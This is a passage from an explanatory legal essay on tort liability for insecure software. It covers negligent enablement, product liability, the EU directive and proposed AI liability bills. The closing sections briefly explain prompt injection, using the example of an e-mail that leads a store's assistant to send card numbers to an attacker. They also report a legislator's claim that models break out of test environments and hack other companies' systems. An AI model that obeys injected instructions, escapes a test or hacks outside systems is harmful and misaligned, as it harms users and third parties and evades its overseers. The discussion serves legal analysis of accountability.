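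They explained the Restatement's approach by combining three sections that were then in draft. Under Section 19, conduct can be careless because it permits someone else's misconduct. Under Section 37, a person whose conduct has not created a risk of physical harm owes no duty of care, with certain exceptions. Anyone whose conduct has helped create such a risk, even by enabling a wrongdoer, therefore owes the Restatement's general duty of care. Section 34 limits liability to harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless. A jury would decide most of these questions and divide the damages between the enabler and the immediate wrongdoer.

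This approach would almost eliminate the superseding cause defence in a case like the shopper's. Ignoring a reported vulnerability is careless mainly because a criminal may exploit it, so the attack is the kind of risk section 34 covers.

Goldberg and Zipursky argued that courts do not treat enabling someone's wrongdoing as ordinary negligence. For example, courts hold people liable for entrusting a car to a driver they know to be incompetent, but usually not for selling such a driver a car or lending the money for it. Courts had also rejected shooting victims' claims against gun manufacturers. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hold party hosts liable after a guest drove home drunk and killed someone. The court emphasised that an adult guest remains responsible for his own conduct.

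Goldberg and Zipursky accepted that a more distant party is sometimes liable, but on narrower grounds: the law treats the two parties as acting together, both were negligent at the same time, or the distant party had a specific duty to protect the victim. Rustad and Koenig's comparison with hotels and malls relies on the last ground, so they would still need to explain why a vendor owes such a duty to a stranger.

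The entrustment cases are an imperfect comparison because a car dealer gives up control of the car, whereas a vendor can often update software after selling it. The dealer also equips the person who causes the harm, while the vendor supplies a flawed product to the store and an attacker exploits the flaw. The vendor is more like the maker of the faulty burglar alarm, although the courts were also unsympathetic to the plaintiff in that case.

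Even if courts adopted the Restatement's approach, the shopper would still face the obstacle of financial loss. The three sections concern physical harm, and Musser notes that a separate Restatement volume on economic harm includes no general duty to avoid accidentally causing financial loss.

### Whether product liability avoids the problem

In 2023 Zipursky and Chinmayi Sharma argued for product liability for insecure software in a Lawfare essay, "Who's Afraid of Products Liability?" They called for legislation that would treat software as a product and make liability waivers unenforceable. They preferred product liability because it focuses on whether a design is safe, and a vendor could not defend itself merely by showing that it had followed existing security frameworks. Musser pointed out that they discussed only the risk of cyberattacks, even though Zipursky had earlier helped show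 how strongly courts resist enabling torts.

The two positions are compatible if a legislature creates the new liability. Goldberg and Zipursky were describing what courts do under existing tort law, and they expressly left aside whether governments should regulate enabling conduct. They treated dram shop acts, which make bars liable for harm done by drunk customers, as deliberate departures from the common law. A statute on insecure software could be another such departure.

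The positions are harder to reconcile if ordinary product liability is meant to cover hacking without a special rule. Musser lists cases in which courts rejected product claims over bullets used in a mass shooting, fertiliser used in a terrorist bomb and Tylenol capsules that someone had poisoned. In each case the plaintiff blamed the product's design, but a third party's crime came between the manufacturer and the injury. Besides classifying software as a product, a statute would therefore need to state that a criminal attack does not automatically end the vendor's liability.

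### The landlord and the doorman

Musser objected more broadly to recent proposals, most of which would impose liability only when an attacker exploits a vulnerability. Musser compared this form of enabling tort with one that courts accept. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a landlord knew about a series of assaults in the building's common areas but stopped employing a doorman. An attacker then assaulted a tenant, and a federal appeals court held the landlord liable.

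Musser saw similarities between the landlord and a software vendor. Only the landlord could secure the common areas, much as a vendor is often the only party able to fix its code, and software users entrust valuable data to the vendor. But the landlord's duty depended on knowing that crimes were already happening. The landlord would also have been liable for carelessly injuring a tenant directly, whereas a vendor is generally not liable for financial losses that its bugs cause. Musser found it odd to hold vendors liable for helping a criminal cause a loss when they would not be liable for carelessly causing the same loss themselves.

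The objection about knowledge barely weakens Rustad and Koenig's proposal, which concentrates on known vulnerabilities and would let a court consider news of attacks on similar companies. The objection about direct harm is more serious. Rustad and Koenig could answer it only by also allowing claims for ordinary bugs, which would greatly increase vendors' potential liability.

Musser was surprised that supporters of software liability had said so little about the comparison with landlords and shopkeepers. Rustad and Koenig had made that comparison in 2005, but Musser's article does not cite them, even in a footnote giving examples of calls for reform since 1979.

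### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

To show the effect of limiting liability to vulnerabilities, Musser compared two incidents that each caused about $10 billion in losses. In 2017 Russian-backed hackers inserted the NotPetya malware into accounting software made by Linkos Group, a Ukrainian company. In 2024 CrowdStrike, a security company, distributed a faulty update that disabled computers around the world. According to Musser, commentators largely agreed that CrowdStrike had cut corners, while Linkos almost certainly could not have stopped such a sophisticated attack. Yet nearly all current proposals would expose a company like Linkos, but not CrowdStrike, to possible liability.

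Rustad and Koenig proposed a negligence claim, so Linkos would not be liable if it had taken reasonable care. Only the CrowdStrike half of this comparison counts against them. Their tort would give CrowdStrike's customers nothing, because no criminal was involved. Hackers are hard to trace, which explains why their victims need another defendant, but not why those victims should be better off than people who suffer the same loss through a vendor's mistake.

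Musser also warned that the distinction could encourage vendors to release bad patches. Intel once fixed a vulnerability in some of its processors with a patch that slowed them by up to 50%, and a court dismissed the customers' negligence claims under the economic loss rule. If vendors had to pay for exploited vulnerabilities but not for harmful patches, they would have a reason to release a patch even when it harmed customers more than the original flaw was likely to.

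### Malpractice liability to a limited group

Musser would extend liability to both bugs and vulnerabilities but restrict who can sue. The proposal is modeled on professional malpractice law, which lets a client recover financial losses from a careless lawyer despite having a contract. The law makes this exception because professionals usually promise careful work, not a particular result, and clients cannot judge the work themselves. Musser argued that software buyers are in the same position because no vendor can promise a program without bugs and customers usually cannot inspect the source code.

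People in privity or "near-privity" with the vendor would have the right to sue. Outsiders could sue only in narrow circumstances, such as when they belonged to a limited group the vendor knew would rely on its work. Musser gives a possible example, a case that law graduates brought against the developer of faulty software that reported their bar exam results. In the earlier example, the store could sue but the shopper almost certainly could not. This reverses Chandler's approach, in which the lack of a contract helped the victim by keeping the vendor's licence terms out of the case.

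Musser defended the restriction in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software* (2025) by comparing software failures with a blackout in New York. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), a tenant who fell on the stairs during the blackout sued the electricity company. New York's highest court held that the company owed a duty to the landlord, who paid for the electricity in that part of the building, but not to the tenant. Software creates a similar danger of ruinous liability because every customer receives the same code, one failure can cause losses far beyond those customers, and a few vendors may dominate a market. CrowdStrike, for example, had about 20% of the market for endpoint protection, software that secures individual computers and other devices.

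A cap on damages might not solve this problem. One federal proposal would limit liability to 15% of a vendor's annual revenue. Musser calculated that if the cap applied separately to each plaintiff and 425 large companies sued, the total could reach 6,375% of annual revenue (425 × 15%). If the cap applied to all claims together, the first plaintiffs to win might take the full amount.

Musser answered the objection about excluded shoppers by arguing that a breach usually costs the affected business far more than it costs any individual customer. The business therefore has more reason to sue, and its claim would still encourage vendors to take care. This is a reasonable answer about deterrence, but it does not compensate the shopper. The shopper could sue the store, which might then try to recover the money from the vendor. However, the economic loss rule could also block the shopper's claim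 against the store, as the differences between states in the Target ruling show.

There are also doubts about treating programmers as professionals. Scott found in 2008 that courts usually rejected malpractice claims against programmers because they had no licensing system like those for lawyers or doctors. An Indiana court was more receptive in 1986, comparing the buyer of a custom accounting system to a client seeking legal advice. But Scott noted that hundreds of people may work on one program, and only some would qualify as professionals. Musser acknowledged that malpractice normally applies to individuals, whereas most developers are employees of large companies, and presented malpractice as a starting point, not a complete solution.

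Near-privity alone would not protect a vendor with millions of direct customers. Musser suggested allowing such a vendor to combine all claims over one flaw into a single mandatory class action. The court would divide a fixed percentage of the vendor's annual profits among the claimants, and those with the largest losses could not opt out and sue separately.

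## Federal plans, open source and AI developers, 2013 to 2026

Judges had been reluctant to extend negligence law to insecure software, so many later plans relied on legislation. In *Bad Code*, a series Lawfare collected in 2013, Jane Chong called on both Congress and the courts to act. She quoted Rustad and Koenig's complaint that software companies blame intrusions on skilled criminals and careless users and overlook their own flawed designs and inadequate testing. Chong agreed that vendors should bear more of the cost, but warned that a system without realistic limits could expose the industry to "crushing liability".

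Advocates of vendor liability often compare software with cars. In the 1960s American courts hesitated to make carmakers pay for injuries that a safer design would have prevented, but over the next thirty years they reversed themselves. Chong accepted only part of the comparison. Defective cars mostly cause injuries and property damage, but software ranges from video games to aircraft navigation, so the harm from a flaw varies widely. Congress also helped reform the car industry by giving a federal agency the power to set vehicle safety rules in 1966. Rustad and Koenig, by contrast, had built their tort from existing legal materials so that judges could adopt it themselves.

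Chong also answered critics who thought that liability would punish honest mistakes. The security writer Roger Grimes had argued that all software contains security bugs, so every vendor would be liable, down to one-person firms. Carnegie Mellon estimated that commercial software has 20 to 30 bugs per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, Windows XP, with at least 40 million lines, would have had at least 800,000 bugs. But the security company Qualys found, from 40 million scans, that 10% of vulnerabilities accounted for 90% of security exposures. Chong concluded that the law could concentrate on the worst flaws, some of which were inexcusable. Chong's main example was the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than the space set aside for it can hold. Chong called it entirely preventable. Lipner later reported that the tools for finding memory errors, which include buffer overflows,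 missed some, so Chong's claim looks too confident.

In the final part of the series, published by The New Republic, Chong set out ways to limit liability. Software for life-critical systems and infrastructure would have to meet stricter standards than ordinary commercial programs. Courts would judge negligence by how a vendor developed its software, not by the number of vulnerabilities found, because a high count may only mean that a program is popular. A vendor could defend itself by showing that it had followed best practices, an idea close to the safe harbor Dempsey proposed in 2024. Rustad and Koenig focused on the particular flaw and what the vendor knew about it. A vendor that had good procedures but ignored one serious report would therefore be more likely to be held liable under their tort than under Chong's proposal, although Chong would also penalise makers of critical software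 for failing to fix flaws in time.

Chong was willing to use either private lawsuits or government fines. One model was a 2006 Indiana statute that requires database owners to tell people about a security breach. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, and owners need not compensate anyone. A similar law for vendors would avoid crushing liability but would not provide the compensation that Rustad and Koenig wanted.

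### The Solarium Commission and the National Cybersecurity Strategy

The federal plan most like negligent enablement came from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to recommend a national strategy for defence against cyberattacks. In its 2020 report, the commission proposed a law making "final goods assemblers" liable for damage when attackers exploit known, unpatched vulnerabilities. The final goods assembler is the company that supplies the finished product to users, including any components that others wrote.

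Both plans would make a company liable when a criminal exploits a flaw that the company neglected. The commission's rule covers only known flaws, while Rustad and Koenig's tort also covers flaws that the vendor should have known about. If vendors are liable only for known flaws, they have a reason not to look for more, and the broader tort removes that reason. The commission's rule is more certain, however, because a court can usually establish whether somebody had reported a flaw more easily than whether a careful vendor would have found it.

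In March 2023 the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy called for legislation on software liability. The legislation would stop vendors with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract, require more care in high-risk uses, and include a safe harbor for secure development. Rustad and Koenig had also wanted courts to disregard unfair disclaimers, but such resemblances don't show that they influenced either plan. DFRLab traced the literature on software liability back to 1967, so the officials could have found the general idea in many places.

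The strategy could not create liability without Congress. In 2025 Musser still discussed software liability as a set of proposals, and the bills that members of Congress put forward in autumn 2026 concerned AI developers.

### What 123 works on software liability recommended

DFRLab's 2024 survey shows roughly where other writers stood on the choices Rustad and Koenig made. The researchers gathered 171 works, some from one expert's keyword searches and the rest from an expert group's existing list. They kept the 123 that were accessible and relevant, the latest from 2023. Two people then scored whether each work endorsed, criticised or only mentioned particular features of a liability system. DFRLab warned that the selection and scoring were subjective, so the counts do not represent the whole field.

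Of the 123 works, 106 discussed product liability, negligence or both. Product liability came up in 97, negligence in 95 and both in 86. Only seven works endorsed both theories. Product liability had more supporters than negligence but also more opponents, so negligence, the theory Rustad and Koenig had chosen, was less divisive.

Writers also disagreed with the courts about financial loss. Most works that specified which harms should count included economic as well as physical harm. This supports Rustad and Koenig's aim but does not help a plaintiff in a state whose courts apply the economic loss rule.

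Forty works considered whether the law should take account of the software user's conduct, such as failing to install a patch. Nine endorsed the idea and two criticised it. DFRLab also described an alternative from a 2011 article by Terrence August and Tunay Tunca, "patch liability", under which vendors would pay what their customers spend on installing patches. This would give vendors a reason to release fewer flaws even if no attacker used them. But if the customer were a store, the store would receive the payment, and a shopper whose card number had already been stolen would get nothing.

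### Open source software

Open source software may have no vendor. Academics, researchers and hobbyists write much of it and publish their code under a licence that disclaims responsibility for harm. They earn nothing from it, cannot control who uses it or for what purpose, and could not pay the damages after a large breach. DFRLab argued that the threat of lawsuits would drive volunteers away and discourage even corporate employees from contributing security fixes. A court would also have trouble deciding which of a project's dozens or hundreds of contributors to hold liable.

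None of the surveyed works that discussed open source developers supported making them liable, but there were only nine such works, and DFRLab's researchers had already formed the same view.

The Learned Hand formula would not protect these volunteers. A popular component may end up in thousands of products, so the possible loss L is very large. If P × L exceeds the cost of a thorough security audit, the formula would require the audit even of an unpaid author. An exemption therefore needs another basis. Two of the foundations of Rustad and Koenig's tort, sales warranties and the liability of hotels and shopping malls, concern businesses dealing with customers, so neither fits an unpaid author very well.

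Chong defended an exemption by comparing open source software to a cake that comes with its recipe. Users can examine and change the code, so in Chong's view they become responsible for it. This argument is reasonable against a claim by a company with its own programmers, but much weaker against the shopper, who never received the code and had no say in whether the store used it. Chong also argued that code is a form of expression, so badly designed liability rules could burden speech that the First Amendment protects, whoever sues.

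The usual reply is that liability can fall on the company that builds the code into a product. The 2023 strategy expressly took this position, and the Solarium Commission's rule for final goods assemblers has a similar effect. DFRLab suggested that vendors' security obligations could include responsible use of open source code, which would encourage vendors to check the code and contribute improvements. Suppose the flaw in the store's payment program is in a volunteer's component, and the vendor ignores the volunteer's published fix for six months. The vendor chose the component, earns money from the product and can send the fix to its customers, so the reasons for exempting the volunteer do not apply to the vendor.

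The shopper could still sue only the store if the store downloaded a free program and installed it without any vendor's help. Chong would still allow liability for a company that gives its software away but keeps the code secret and collects users' data, since the data takes the place of a fee.

### The European Union's product liability directive

The European Union took a different approach from the American plans. Directive 2024/2853, adopted in October 2024, replaces a 1985 law on defective products. It imposes strict liability, so an injured person must prove only a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

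The directive's definition of a product includes software, and its recitals, the explanatory passages before the legal articles, name AI systems as an example. The directive excludes free and open source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for a defect in it, but the volunteer who developed it cannot. The recitals also treat software supplied in exchange for personal data as generally commercial, much as Chong had suggested.

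Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of a person who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability, a case in which a court applying American law might refuse to hold the manufacturer liable. A manufacturer also cannot exclude its liability by contract. An injured European would therefore avoid two of the main obstacles that Rustad and Koenig's plaintiff faces, the superseding cause defence and the software licence.

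The directive compensates individuals for death, personal injury, property damage and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data used in business. Under its recitals, purely financial loss and breaches of privacy still do not by themselves create liability. In the earlier example, the shopper could not use the directive to recover the cost of sorting out fraudulent charges. The store could not claim for its deleted sales records either, because it is a business and used the data professionally. The directive therefore closely matches Rustad and Koenig's views on third-party crime but would do little for the victims they had most in mind, although national negligence law may offer those victims another claim.

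### When a person misuses an AI model

Misuse of an AI model can also harm a stranger. If a criminal persuades a model to write the program that steals the shopper's card number, the case resembles negligent enablement, because the developer's carelessness may have helped a criminal whom the victim cannot trace. But the AI developer supplied a tool to the criminal, whereas the vendor in the earlier example supplied a flawed program to the store. The developer is therefore closer to the gun manufacturers in Goldberg and Zipursky's examples, which courts refused to hold liable.

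The resemblance is stronger when an attacker takes control of an AI system that the victim or a business relies on. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an e-mail, and the model follows them. DFRLab listed code vulnerable to prompt injection as an example of insecure software. If a prompt injection made the store's AI assistant send card numbers to an attacker, Rustad and Koenig's argument would apply to the assistant's vendor almost unchanged.

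The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would judge AI systems partly by their design. Under the text reproduced by congress.wiki, a plaintiff alleging a defective design must normally prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided foreseeable risks, and that omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Although this is a form of product liability, the test is much the same as in negligence, since it depends on whether the developer could reasonably have done better. A plaintiff might point to a safeguard that a rival model already had. The test is based on what was possible when the developer sold or distributed the product, so it helps plaintiffs less when someone discovers a dangerous use later. Rustad and Koenig's tort suits that situation better because a vendor can become liable by ignoring a new report.

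A model strict liability bill published by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, goes much further for AI models whose weights the developer releases. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has them can run and modify it. For five years after release, the developer would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model or versions derived from it. Companies that build the model into their own products would be exempt, and contracts requiring them to cover the developer's losses would be void.

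The Future of Life Institute's bill would make the original developer liable because releasing the weights gives up control over what happens to the model. This is almost the reverse of how open source software is usually treated. Writers on open source exempt the original author partly because the author cannot control what happens to the code, and they place liability on the company that assembles the product. The difference is easier to defend for a large company that could have tested the model or kept the weights private than for a small research group, where the foreseeability requirement would matter a great deal.

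A separate product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) takes a middle position, treating the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party alters the model both substantially and unforeseeably. Distributors and companies that deploy the model can share liability in proportion to their contributions to the harm. If the technique for removing a model's safeguards is well known, a criminal who uses it has probably made a foreseeable change, so the developer would still count as the manufacturer.

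Some senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models over misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Brenner and Clarke, by contrast, had wanted criminal penalties in place of private lawsuits.

### When the model itself causes the harm

A model can also damage somebody's computers without a criminal directing it. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems." Such a case is not negligent enablement, because there is no other wrongdoer between the company and the victim. The developer also loses its best argument for superseding cause for the same reason.

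Proving carelessness may be harder. The developer can say that it tested the model with the best available methods, and the victim may be unable to find out why the model acted as it did. Ramakrishnan proposed in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that courts borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability, which sometimes lets a plaintiff use the accident itself as evidence of a defect, as when a new car's brakes fail with no other apparent cause. Ramakrishnan would apply the same reasoning to negligence when a model's behaviour closely resembles a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly falls short of what people can legitimately expect. The case could then go to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless.

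A model that breaks into another company's network would be an obvious candidate for the doctrine. The jury could still find that the developer had taken reasonable care, so the doctrine does not impose strict liability. It also leaves in place the economic loss rule, which could bar the hacked company's claim if its losses are entirely financial. Ramakrishnan acknowledged that tort law has other limits as a way of governing AI that neither judges nor legislators could remove by changing the liability rules.

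An essay on frontier AI in Lawfare argued for using tort law because a regulatory system would probably need federal legislation that Congress might not pass. In the autumn of 2026, several legislators tried to change both regulation and liability. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed a draft CLAIM Act. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, it would clarify developers' liability for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as running programs or using websites. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described the draft as a way for injured people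 to seek damages from developers.

The SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs sponsors with Representatives Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, combines regulation with liability. As Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explained in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous models. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company hacked by a model during a test would seem to be covered even if it had never dealt with the developer.

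The word "unintended" makes it less clear whether the draft covers misuse. If it refers to the developer's intentions, it could include a theft that a criminal ordered the model to commit. If it refers only to actions that nobody requested, the victim of that theft would need a different claim. The draft had one Republican sponsor in early December 2026, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

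Europe has a similar gap. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) described renewed calls for legislation after incidents involving AI agents, and questions about who is responsible for harm during testing and before commercial release. The new product liability directive may not help in such cases, because it applies to products that a company has placed on the market or put into service, and a model that escapes from a test may not yet meet either condition.
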